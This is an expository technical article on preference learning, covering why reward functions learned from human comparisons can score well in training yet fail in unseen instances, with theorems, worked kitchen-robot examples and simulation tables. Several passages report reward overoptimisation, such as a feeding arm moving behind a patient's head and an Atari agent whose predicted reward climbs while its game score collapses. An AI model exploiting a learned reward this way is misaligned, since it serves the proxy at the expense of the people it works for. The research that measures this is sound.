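# Transfer of learned rewards from training to unseen test instances in preference learning

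## Reward estimates, problem instances and the transfer problem

Preference learning methods infer what a person wants from a machine without asking them to write it as a formula. The machine shows two ways of doing a task, and the person picks the better one. After a number of these choices, an algorithm fits a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a score. Roboticists use preference learning to adapt delivery robots, cars and robot arms to the people around them. Developers of language models use it to train systems that summarise texts and answer questions.

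The fitted function is an estimate of the person's real preferences, and researchers usually judge it by the behaviour it produces in the situation where the person made the choices. This can mislead them, because an estimate can do very well in its training environment and much worse in a new one, even when the two are fairly similar. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) showed this in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, a paper for the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), and called it the transfer problem.

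### How choices become a reward estimate

Suppose a robot can take path P or path Q across a room. Someone, usually an engineer who knows the domain, has chosen a list of features, which are measured properties of a path such as its length or its distance from people. Write φ(P) for the feature values of P. The usual assumption in robotics is that the user's reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features:

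R(P) = w · φ(P) = w₁φ₁(P) + w₂φ₂(P) + … + wₙφₙ(P)

The weights w measure how much each feature matters to this particular user. The algorithm is given the features and has to learn the weights. The reward estimate, ŵ, is its best guess at w.

If the user always picks the path with the higher reward, then choosing P over Q means that w · (φ(P) − φ(Q)) ≥ 0. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) describe this inequality as dividing the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and ruling out one side. Each further choice adds another inequality, and the weights that satisfy all of them form the feasible set. This set contains the true weights, usually along with infinitely many others.

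Real people are less consistent than this, especially when the two paths are about equally good. Most work therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the better path is only more likely to win:

Pr(user picks P over Q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(P) − R(Q)) / β))

Here β sets the amount of noise in the choices, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Robotics papers often leave β out, which is the same as setting it to 1. Two paths with equal reward then each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The better path has a 60% chance if the rewards differ by 0.4 and an 88% chance if they differ by 2.

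There are two common ways to get an estimate from these probabilities. The first, used in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), is to start with a probability distribution over weights and update it by Bayes' rule after each answer, so that weights that made the answer likely gain probability. The average of the final distribution can then serve as ŵ. The second is to search for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) does this with a learned function in place of the weighted sum, and developers of language models do it with a large neural network, called the reward model.

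In the weighted-sum case, each comparison depends on the features of the two paths only through the difference φ(P) − φ(Q). A feature with the same value in both paths cancels out, so the answer gives no information about its weight, and this causes most of the problems described below.

The choice model is an assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) argues that people's choices may depend on regret, roughly how far a piece of behaviour falls short of the best available, rather than on its summed reward. In its experiments, policies trained under the regret model tended to do better with both human and synthetic choices. A wrong choice model can make a reward estimate inaccurate even in the training environment, so this problem is separate from transfer.

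### Instances and planners

A planner is a program that turns a reward estimate into behaviour by searching the available paths and returning the one with the highest estimated reward, so we can treat it as a function from weights to behaviour. The available paths depend on the instance, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora define as the robot's possible states and actions, a start, a set of goals and a collection of constraints. Moving the goal to the other side of the room makes a new instance, and so does changing the robot. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which the learner asks questions using one make of robot arm to learn a reward for another.

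A small change in the weights often leaves the best path unchanged, but a slightly larger one can move it to the other side of an obstacle. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car and planned a path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously. An estimate of the weights can therefore be far off and still produce the right path, or be nearly right and produce the wrong one.

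### What the measures measure

Scoring an estimate properly requires the true weights, but nobody knows a real person's true weights. Researchers therefore simulate users whose weights they set themselves.

*Relative reward* is the user's true reward for the path that the planner returns under the estimate, divided by the best true reward available in that instance. With positive rewards it runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the user could not have got anything better. (If all rewards are negative the ratio has to be turned upside down, and if the signs are mixed the rewards need rescaling first.)

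*Regret* is the same comparison as a difference: the best true reward available minus the true reward obtained. Zero is perfect.

*Weight alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true weights:

alignment = (ŵ · w) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine similarity between the learned and true reward weight vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. It ignores their lengths, which is sensible because doubling every weight doesn't change the planner's decisions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) is one of many robotics papers that use this measure to evaluate learning.

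Relative reward and regret measure what the user actually gets, but only in the instance where they are computed. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot that learns to carry dishes around one kitchen. A high relative reward there gives no direct information about its performance in a different kitchen. Alignment has the same value in every instance because it compares only weights, so it also takes no account of the planner. Wilde and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that this makes alignment useless as a test error, since its value doesn't change in a new scenario, whatever the robot does there.

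Researchers can also test a reward estimate without knowing the true weights, by measuring how well it predicts choices the learner has not yet seen. This test works with real people, but its result depends on which comparisons it includes.

### Two kitchens

Suppose a kitchen robot's routes are scored on three features, where higher is better: speed, clearance (distance from people and furniture) and floor dryness. The user's true weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so the user cares mostly about the robot not driving through puddles. The learner's estimate is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The training kitchen is dry everywhere and has three routes, A, B and C. The test kitchen has a wet patch and two routes, D and E.

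| Kitchen | Route | Speed, clearance, dryness | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A | (10, 2, 10) | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Training | B | (7, 7, 10) | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Training | C | (2, 10, 10) | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Test | D | (9, 9, 0) | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Test | E | (8, 8, 10) | 9.2 | 8.0 |

In the training kitchen, the true weights and the estimate both give B the highest reward. Relative reward is 1 and regret is 0, so the learning has succeeded by any reward-based measure. The estimate also correctly predicts that the user prefers B to both A and C. In the test kitchen, the planner chooses D because its estimated reward is 9, compared with 8 for E. The user gets a true reward of 3.6 when 9.2 was available, so relative reward falls to 0.39 and regret rises to 5.6.

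This happens because dryness never varied in training. The user's choice of B over A implies that the speed weight is at most 5/3 of the clearance weight, and the choice of B over C implies that it is at least 3/5 of the clearance weight. Dryness is 10 on every route, so its weight appears in neither inequality, and the feasible set contains every possible value of that weight.

Asking more questions in the same kitchen would not help the learner estimate the dryness weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 5) both give B a 60% chance of beating A, as do the true weights. A thousand more answers would make the speed and clearance estimates more precise but leave the dryness weight wherever the learner's starting assumptions had put it. Zero is a plausible result, since a learner that starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them only to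 fit the choices will never change the dryness weight.

Some estimates in the feasible set pass this test. If the weights sum to 1, the planner takes D only when the dryness weight is below 1/11. But it is easy to find other kitchens where the remaining estimates fail. For example, if a slightly slower and tighter dry route, (6, 6, 10), replaces E, the robot goes through the water even with an estimate of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and earns a true reward of 3.6 instead of 8.4.

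Alignment would have given a warning here, since the earlier estimate's alignment is only 0.43. Another estimate, (0.26, 0.14, 0.60), has an alignment of 0.99. With it, the planner takes A in the training kitchen, a small mistake with a relative reward of 0.95, and takes E in the test kitchen, where it makes no mistake. This estimate therefore does worse than the earlier one in training but much better in the test. Wilde and Alonso-Mora show a similar reversal with a simulated vehicle whose paths trade length against smoothness. Two estimates had the same alignment, 0.98. Their regrets were 0.08 and 0.52 with the goal in one place, and 0.17 and 0 with the goal in another, so the estimate that did worse for the first goal did better for the second.

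This can also happen when a feature varies. Suppose the dry routes in training had also been the roomy ones, with clearance and dryness differing by equal amounts within each pair. The choices would then determine only the sum of the two weights, and the learner could give weight to the wrong feature. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) attribute failures of robot rewards in new environments to such accidental correlations, though their robots learn from demonstrations rather than choices.

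Robotics researchers now recognise that a fixed training environment is a limitation. Tung and colleagues note that the environment determines which paths are possible, and therefore which features a learner can observe. In their simulations, one baseline used the same environment for every question, with paths planned from its current best guess of the reward. The correlation between its estimated rewards and the true rewards levelled off at about 0.6, which they attribute to the baseline being limited to the features in that environment.

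### New instances and harder optimisation

The estimate in the example failed because the kitchen changed, but the same loss can occur when the environment, start, goals and constraints all stay the same. If the training kitchen had contained a freshly mopped shortcut, F, with features (9, 9, 0), and the planner's search had been too crude to find it, the user would never have compared F with anything and the robot would have taken B. A better planner installed later would find F, which the estimate scores at 9 against 7 for B, and relative reward would drop from 1 to 0.41. The drop would occur because the new planner optimised harder and reached behaviour that the training choices did not cover.

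Tien and colleagues measured this second kind of failure in simulated robot tasks, including one in which an arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The learner had over 52,000 comparisons and predicted unseen ones with 97.6% accuracy. But in almost all the training runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward came to depend on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The signed difference is even lower behind the patient's head, so the arm that optimised the learned reward went there. It scored 277 on the learned reward, against 124 for an arm trained on the true reward. On the true reward it scored −27 against 129, and it fed the patient successfully in 60% of attempts instead of 99%. The learned reward was higher for the worse robot, so a weak optimiser cannot explain the failure.

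*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an older example from Atari games. A new agent learned from scratch against a frozen, fully trained reward model in the same game. During training, the predicted reward climbed while the actual game score collapsed.

For language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a curve to the effect. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. They measured how far this moves the system from its starting behaviour by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). True reward followed

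R = d(a − b·d)

with a and b depending on the reward model. This rises at first, peaks at d = a/2b and then falls. Gao and colleagues put the fall down mainly to answers leaving the range on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the model may go on rewarding length after length has stopped helping. The "true" reward here came from a larger reward model standing in for people, so the curve shows a gap between two models and leaves out any gap between the larger one and real human judgement.

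How much it helps to optimise against a reward estimate depends on the data used to learn it. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The distinction between the two causes matters because evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other, and they call for different precautions. An experiment that increases optimisation on a fixed task does not directly show what happens in new kitchens. Stopping the optimiser early, or collecting new choices about the behaviour it has reached, addresses the mopped shortcut. Neither helps much in the test kitchen, where the planner made its error in a single comparison of two routes.

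*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) makes a similar distinction for language models. Its "prompt shift" means training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, which is a change of instance. Its "response shift" keeps the source of the prompts but takes the answers from different models. One of those models had already gone through repeated preference training, so this shift is close to harder optimisation but not quite the same. In practice, a change of instance and harder optimisation often occur together, since a system in a new environment will also be optimising there.

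Wilde and Alonso-Mora state the transfer problem for new instances and prove that a good score in training guarantees nothing above zero in the worst test instance. They suggest three possible remedies for future work, but the paper has no experiments on them. The first is to measure reward in several test instances, as is common elsewhere in machine learning. The second is to select those instances actively or adversarially, looking for ones where the estimate does badly, which could yield a bound on the error in any instance. The third is to alter the estimate after learning by solving a problem with two objectives, which are to keep the reward it collected in training and to maximize the worst-case reward in the test instance.

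## What can be proved about reward in unseen instances

Wilde and Alonso-Mora support their examples with two worst-case theorems. In Theorem 1, they prove that unless the estimated weights align perfectly with the true ones, the regret they can cause has no upper limit, however close to 1 the alignment is. In Theorem 2, they show that if an estimate earns a relative reward of at least δ in its training instance, for some δ below 1, there are test instances in which its relative reward has no lower bound above 0.

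Both results depend on how large the features can get and which signs they can take. Guarantees exist under some restrictions on the features, and they help identify which errors in an estimate are dangerous in a new instance.

### Alignment and regret

We can prove Theorem 1 with two paths, P and Q. We scale the user's weight vector w and the estimated weight vector ŵ to length 1, write α for their alignment, and let d = w − ŵ. If P has the features of Q plus d, the user's reward for P is higher than for Q by w · d = 1 − α. The estimated reward for P is lower by the same amount, so the planner takes Q. If P instead has the features of Q plus 1,000d, the planner still takes Q and the user loses 1,000 times as much. We can make this multiple as large as we like, so regret has no limit.

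This construction needs features that can grow forever, which real features rarely do. A sensible route through a kitchen has a maximum length, for example. Let D be the greatest distance between the feature vectors of any two paths in an instance. If α is at least 0, regret in that instance is at most

‖w‖ · D · √(1 − α²)

This is because the planner chose the path with the highest estimated reward, so the features of the user's best path minus those of the chosen path cannot have a positive estimated reward. The user loses most when this difference is at right angles to ŵ. The loss then depends only on the part of w at right angles to ŵ, which has length ‖w‖√(1 − α²). In the wet kitchen described earlier, where the estimate (0.5, 0.5, 0) sent the robot through a puddle, D is 10.1 and the formula gives a maximum regret of 6.1. The actual regret was 5.6.

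Alignment therefore gives a guarantee once we know the range of the features, but the guarantee weakens when a new environment widens that range. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.1) and the estimate is (1, 0). The alignment is 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. If the choice is between paths with features (1, 0) and (0, 100), the planner takes the first and the user gets a reward of 1 when 10 was available. If the second path instead has features (0, 1000), the user still gets 1 when 100 was available. An error in a small weight hardly affects alignment, but the user's loss depends on the weight multiplied by the feature.

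### A floor on relative reward

A guarantee holds for every instance if all the weights are positive and no feature is ever negative. Let m and M be the smallest and largest ratios of a feature's true weight to its estimated weight. Let T̂ be the path the planner returns and T* the best path for the user.

Every true weight is at least m times its estimate, so the true reward of T̂ is at least m times its estimated reward. The planner chose T̂, so its estimated reward is at least as high as that of T*. Every true weight is also at most M times its estimate, so the estimated reward of T* is at least 1/M times its true reward. Putting these together gives

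R(T̂) ≥ m · (ŵ · φ(T̂)) ≥ m · (ŵ · φ(T*)) ≥ (m/M) · R(T*)

Relative reward is therefore at least m/M, whatever the layout, goals or dynamics of the instance. If the planner reaches only a fraction ρ of the best estimated reward, the same argument gives a lower bound of ρm/M.

With true weights of (0.5, 0.5) and estimated weights of (0.6, 0.4), the ratios of true to estimated weight are 0.83 and 1.25. Dividing the smaller ratio by the larger shows that the user gets at least 0.67 of the best available reward. No higher guarantee is possible for these weights. If the available paths have features (2.01, 0) and (0, 3), the planner chooses the first because its estimated reward is 1.206, against 1.2 for the second. The true rewards are 1.005 and 1.5, so the user gets 0.67 of the best available reward.

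These are also the weights in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's vehicle example, where both features are costs and all rewards are negative. The same argument applies to costs if we invert the ratio. The table compares the floor with the lowest relative reward in the examples so far.

| True weights | Estimate | m | M | Floor m/M | Lowest relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
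| Vehicle (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Kitchen (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.26, 0.14, 0.60) | 0.77 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Kitchen (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.40 | infinite | 0 | 0.39 |

The last row matters most for transfer. When the estimate gives no weight to something the user values, M is infinite and the floor disappears. The floor also disappears if the estimate rewards something the user doesn't care about, because m is then 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reached a related result for proxy rewards, which a system optimises in place of the true reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) summarises their result as showing that optimising a proxy that omits some of the relevant features can be arbitrarily bad in some cases.

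Calculating m and M requires the true weights, which are unknown for a real user, but the feasible set can limit what those weights could be. In the dry training kitchen, the user's choices put the speed weight between 3/5 and 5/3 of the clearance weight. The estimate weights speed and clearance equally, so m/M is at least 0.6 for those two features. The robot will therefore earn at least 0.6 of the best reward in every kitchen whose routes are all equally dry, whichever weights in the feasible set are the true ones. There is no such guarantee for kitchens where dryness varies.

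### Reconciling the floor with Theorem 2

Under Theorem 2, there are test instances with no lower bound above 0. This seems to contradict the floor, because Wilde and Alonso-Mora assume positive weights, and m/M is above 0 for any two positive weight vectors.

A training score doesn't determine the floor, m/M. Suppose one route in the training kitchen is the best on every feature. Every estimate with positive weights then earns a relative reward of 1, including an estimate of (0.99, 0.01) for a user whose weights are (0.5, 0.5). The floor for that estimate is about 0.01, and its relative reward comes very close to this in a test instance with paths (1, 0) and (0, 98). More lopsided estimates have even lower floors and the same perfect training score, so a training score alone can't guarantee a relative reward above 0 in unseen instances.

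The other answer is that features can be negative. Assuming positive weights is harmless in itself, because we can reverse the sign of any feature with a negative weight. A user who dislikes delay, for example, has a positive weight on minus the delay. But the reversed feature then takes negative values, and if other features are positive the floor no longer applies. Suppose a tidying robot has two features, minus the minutes it spends and the number of items it clears. The user weights them (0.5, 0.5) and the estimate is (0.6, 0.4), as before. The robot can clear 2 items on its way without spending any extra time, or spend 50 minutes clearing 70. The true rewards are 1 and 10, but the estimated rewards are 0.8 and −2, so the robot clears 2 items and earns a relative reward of 0.1. If the long job is 500 minutes for 700 items, relative reward falls to 0.01. With the same two weight vectors,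 relative reward was guaranteed to be at least 0.67 when both features were desirable or both were undesirable.

Relative reward also depends on where zero is set. If the rescaling used for rewards of mixed sign sets the worst available path to 0 and the best to 1, any mistake in an instance with two paths scores 0, even when the user would hardly notice the difference between them. Relative rewards from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

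### Rewards that depend on the outcome of an action

In the cases so far, a few weights determine the whole reward function. Some learners can instead assign a separate reward to every event, which leaves much more room for error.

The standard setting for this analysis is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and dynamics that give the probability of each next state after each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

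Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor, and in training it slips 10% of the time. The user's true reward is +1 for a safe crossing and −9 for a slip, so the expected reward for crossing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The expected reward is also 0 if one learner concludes that both outcomes are worth 0, or if another concludes that a safe crossing is worth −1 and a slip +9. All three reward functions therefore lead to the same behaviour in training. If the robot slips 50% of the time in a new building, the true expected reward for crossing falls to −4, but it is still 0 under the first learned reward, which gives the robot no reason to avoid crossing, and +4 under the second, which gives it a strong reason to cross.

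Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this problem is general. Their Theorem 4.2 covers any true reward, any training and test dynamics, and any choice of a number for each state and action. It states that some reward function has the same expected values as the true reward in training and exactly the chosen numbers as its expected values in the test, wherever the two sets of dynamics differ. For instance, a reward of −2.5 for a safe crossing and +22.5 for a slip makes crossing worth +10 in the new building, while the expected reward in training is still 0.

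In the proof, the new reward must satisfy two linear equations for each state and action, one for the training dynamics and one for the test dynamics. The coefficients are the probabilities of the next states. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

The theorem applies to data that depend on the reward only through the Q-function, the expected long-run reward of each action. In the standard models, this includes demonstrations, whether the demonstrator acts perfectly or makes mistakes at random. Even unlimited demonstrations in the training building would not determine the expected reward for crossing the test floor.

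Preference comparisons can do better because the person sees whether the robot slipped and can judge that outcome directly. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every transition possible in training. In their proof, the person compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose reward is 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, if the person prefers the step with probability p, its reward is log(p/(1 − p)). If the person's choices were perfectly consistent, the robot could learn which outcome is better but might not learn by how much, and it needs to know how bad a slip is to decide whether a 10% risk is worth taking.

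This positive result relies on strong assumptions. The learner needs unlimited answers about every possible fragment, including single steps, and the person's mistakes must follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The person also has to see what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Deceives You*, note that earlier analyses of learning from human feedback assume that the person observes the environment fully. A user who judges routes on a map without puddles can't teach the robot about puddles, however many routes they compare. The comparisons also don't determine the reward for a transition that never happens in training, so a test environment that makes that transition possible can cause the same failure again.

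Theorem 4.2 also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the learner can't shift reward between outcomes, so this ambiguity disappears. Skalse and colleagues note that a learner with this restriction effectively assumes that the person's reward doesn't depend on how the action turns out, which may not be true.

### Learning in more than one environment

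Training in a second environment can remove the ambiguity. If the data show that crossing is worth 0 on average when the robot slips 10% of the time and −4 when it slips 50% of the time, the only rewards that fit are +1 for a safe crossing and −9 for a slip. The learner can then work out the expected reward at any other slip rate. With more possible outcomes, it would need more environments.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how different two environments have to be for the reward to be identifiable. Their learner knows the dynamics and sees the complete policies of two experts who share a reward function but act under different dynamics or discount factors. The reward depends only on the state and action, and each expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their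 actions.

With one expert, the learner can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, so there are as many free parameters as states. A second expert provides another expression for the same reward, and setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the long-run values of every state for both experts, which makes 2|S| unknowns if |S| is the number of states. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either expert's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to this constant if and only if the system contains 2|S| − 1 independent equations.

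The environments don't have to differ much. In one test, an agent on a grid of 100 cells moved to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time in one environment and 40% of the time in the other, and this difference was enough to recover the reward. Changing only the discount factor was also enough. The condition also held in all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states. Estimating the dynamics from data can make the condition appear to hold when it doesn't, so Rolland and colleagues derive a safety margin.

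In some environments, no number of experts is enough for the learner to identify the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. An extra reward for sunny days wouldn't change any expert's choices, so the learner can't tell whether the experts have such a reward. But for the same reason, a mistake about it does no harm in a new environment where actions still can't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition for transfer to a third environment. Roughly, it holds when the learner would learn nothing new about the reward from watching an expert there.

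Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with 400 states where wind pushed the agent around. Observing four experts under different winds was never enough to identify the reward, but a policy trained on the recovered reward under a new wind distribution matched the policy trained on the true reward. In a model of company investment, the equations had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification, but the condition for transfer still held for a third environment where productivity shocks varied far more than in training. When they told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, it could identify the reward exactly.

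When the reward is a weighted sum of n features, a learner with unlimited answers under the Bradley-Terry model can determine all n weights if and only if the feature differences between the paths the user compares include n linearly independent vectors. In the dry kitchen, the differences between B and the other routes are (−3, 5, 0) and (5, −3, 0), which are too few to determine three weights. Comparing routes D and E in the wet kitchen adds a third independent difference, (1, 1, −10), so the learner can determine all three.

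In theory, the learner can therefore learn more from one comparison in the right environment than from a thousand in the wrong one. In practice, the user would choose the wet route D only about 4 times in 1,000, so the learner would need many answers to measure the dryness weight precisely, though a few would probably be enough to learn that dryness matters.

All these results also assume that the learner has the right model of human behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that this will never be entirely true. They don't think it is realistic to eliminate both ambiguity and modelling errors when learning from behaviour, except possibly in very narrow domains.

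### Bounds from distances between reward functions

Identifiability results show when a learner could recover the reward exactly, but in practice an estimate is at best close to the true reward. We can use a distance between reward functions to bound regret based on how close the estimate is.

The best-known example is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced as a way of evaluating learned rewards without training a policy. Some changes to a reward function are harmless. In particular, we can choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics. This is called potential shaping. EPIC removes its effect by replacing each reward with an adjusted version:

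C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the expectation is over random states S and S′ and a random action A. One then chooses a coverage distribution, which assigns a probability to each transition between states, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over that distribution. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 when the adjusted rewards correlate perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites.

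Gleave and colleagues prove that if a robot uses an optimal policy for one reward when the other is the true reward R, its regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

The distance doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the bound can cover environments that nobody has tested. The states, actions and discount factor must stay the same, and the states and actions must be finite in number. A second version of the theorem covers continuous states and actions if the rewards are smooth enough. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what happens in the new environment. K times the coverage probability of each transition must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If the coverage distribution omits wet floors and the robot then drives over one, no K is large enough and there is no bound.

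A uniform distribution over all transitions avoids this problem, but K can then be as large as |S|²|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. For a grid with 100 cells and four moves, this maximum is 40,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the regret bound then multiplies the EPIC distance by up to 6.4 million. If ‖R‖₂ is 1, guaranteeing a regret below 1 would require a distance of less than about 0.00000016. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers the plausible transitions and leaves out the rest, which makes K smaller. But choosing it requires predicting which transitions are plausible in an unseen environment.

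A large distance doesn't prove that the robot will fail, either. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards guarantees a minimum regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the robot does, all policies do equally well and regret is always 0.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances designed for one known environment. Like EPIC, a STARC distance is unaffected by potential shaping and scale. It is also unaffected by any shift of reward between outcomes that leaves the expected reward of each action unchanged. It provides both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees similar behaviour, and a large one means that optimising one reward can do real damage according to the other. The upper limit also applies to policies that aren't optimal, so it covers imperfect training.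 Skalse and colleagues found in experiments that STARC distances could track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC. They also argue that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit under their definition of regret. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Gleave and colleagues, which uses a different definition of regret and covers only optimal policies.

But a STARC distance calculated with the training dynamics can't guarantee transfer to new dynamics. For the robot on the wet floor, the true reward of +1 and −9 and the mistaken reward of −1 and +9 have the same expected value in training, so the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0 if they agree everywhere else. Yet they lead to opposite behaviour in the building where the robot slips half the time. The EPIC distance is above 0 as long as the coverage distribution includes every transition, because EPIC compares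 the rewards for slipping and crossing safely separately. EPIC is therefore better when the new dynamics are unknown, although its bound may be too loose to be useful. If we know the test dynamics, a STARC distance calculated for them gives a tighter guarantee.

Computing either distance requires the true reward, or something close to it. For benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest partly avoiding this problem by spending a lot of human effort once on an accurate stand-in reward. The distance from an estimate to the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's error. Researchers can then compare many estimates with little extra effort, but they still need to know how large the stand-in's error is.

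### Worst cases and ordinary cases

None of these results gives the probability of failure. One bad instance is enough to prove that no guarantee exists, even if a robot would never encounter that instance in practice.

Two estimates with the same floor can have very different error rates. Suppose every test instance offers two routes, and the difference between their features is equally likely to point in any direction. The planner then picks the wrong route with probability θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees between the estimated and true weights. For the estimate (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the kitchen, the angle is 65 degrees and the robot picks the wrong route 36% of the time. For the estimate (1, 0), when the user's true weights are (1, 0.1), the angle is 5.7 degrees and the robot picks the wrong route 3% of the time. Both estimates have a floor of 0 because each ignores something the user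 values.

Real instances differ from this distribution because their features tend to vary together, some features hardly vary at all, and most instances offer far more than two routes. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they haven't worked out which kinds of features make the problem worse or allow a tighter bound, and that their simple planning problems leave it unclear how severe the problem is in more complex or real-world settings. In their simulations with random instances, training and test reward correlated weakly in two tasks and strongly in the third.

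## Simulation experiments in which the true preferences are known

Simulations with known true rewards can give some idea of how often a learned reward scores well in training but poorly on unseen instances, which the proofs do not show. Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran such simulations alongside Theorems 1 and 2, using weighted sums of a few features as rewards. Other groups have studied rewards learned by neural networks, which can fail in more ways.

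### One vehicle and two goals

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's vehicle example, in which the ranking of two estimates reverses when the goal moves, uses Dubins paths, the shortest routes for a vehicle that drives forward at constant speed and can't turn more sharply than a given radius allows. The planner chooses this radius. The two features are path length, which measures time, and the integral of squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which measures discomfort or risk. The simulated user prefers lower values of both and weights them equally. Estimate A, (0.4, 0.6), puts more weight on smoothness, and estimate B, (0.6, 0.4), puts more on length.

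| Goal | Weights given to the planner | True reward | Relative reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | True weights | −5.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Training | A | −5.92 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Training | B | −6.36 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Test | True weights | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |
| Test | A | −3.56 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Test | B | −3.39 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row of the published table, the relative reward is given as ".1". This must be a misprint for 1, because B's path earns as much as the user's best path and its regret is 0.

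Wilde and Alonso-Mora also plotted the true reward against the estimated weight on length for five users. The curves bend and sometimes jump, and they differ greatly between the two goals. Still, the reversal reduces the user's reward only slightly, since the lowest relative reward is 0.92.

### Random estimates in three robot tasks

To find out whether this happens outside a hand-picked example, Wilde and Alonso-Mora generated instances and users at random for three tasks:

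- Dubins navigation, with closeness to people as a third feature.
- Driving, where a simulated car has four features: keeping its speed, closeness to another vehicle, staying in lane and orientation on the road.
- Drink serving, where a robot arm has eight features that cover which drink it picks and how it moves over a plate and a stove. The trajectories came from a real robot, which Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues had used in their work on scale feedback.

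They drew 100 weight vectors at random, with each weight between 0 and 1, and picked some of them to be the true weights of simulated users. They treated all 100 vectors as estimates that a learner might have produced, without running a learning algorithm. For each estimate they calculated the relative reward in a training instance and in several test instances, then measured how strongly the training and test rewards were correlated across the 100 estimates. They repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds.

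The Pearson coefficient in the table measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. The Spearman coefficient compares only the rankings, so it is 1 if a better training score always goes with a better test score.

| Task | Coefficient | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pearson | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.97 |
| Navigation | Spearman | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.26 | −0.55 | 0.97 |
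| Driving | Pearson | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.57 | 0.90 |
| Driving | Spearman | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.95 |
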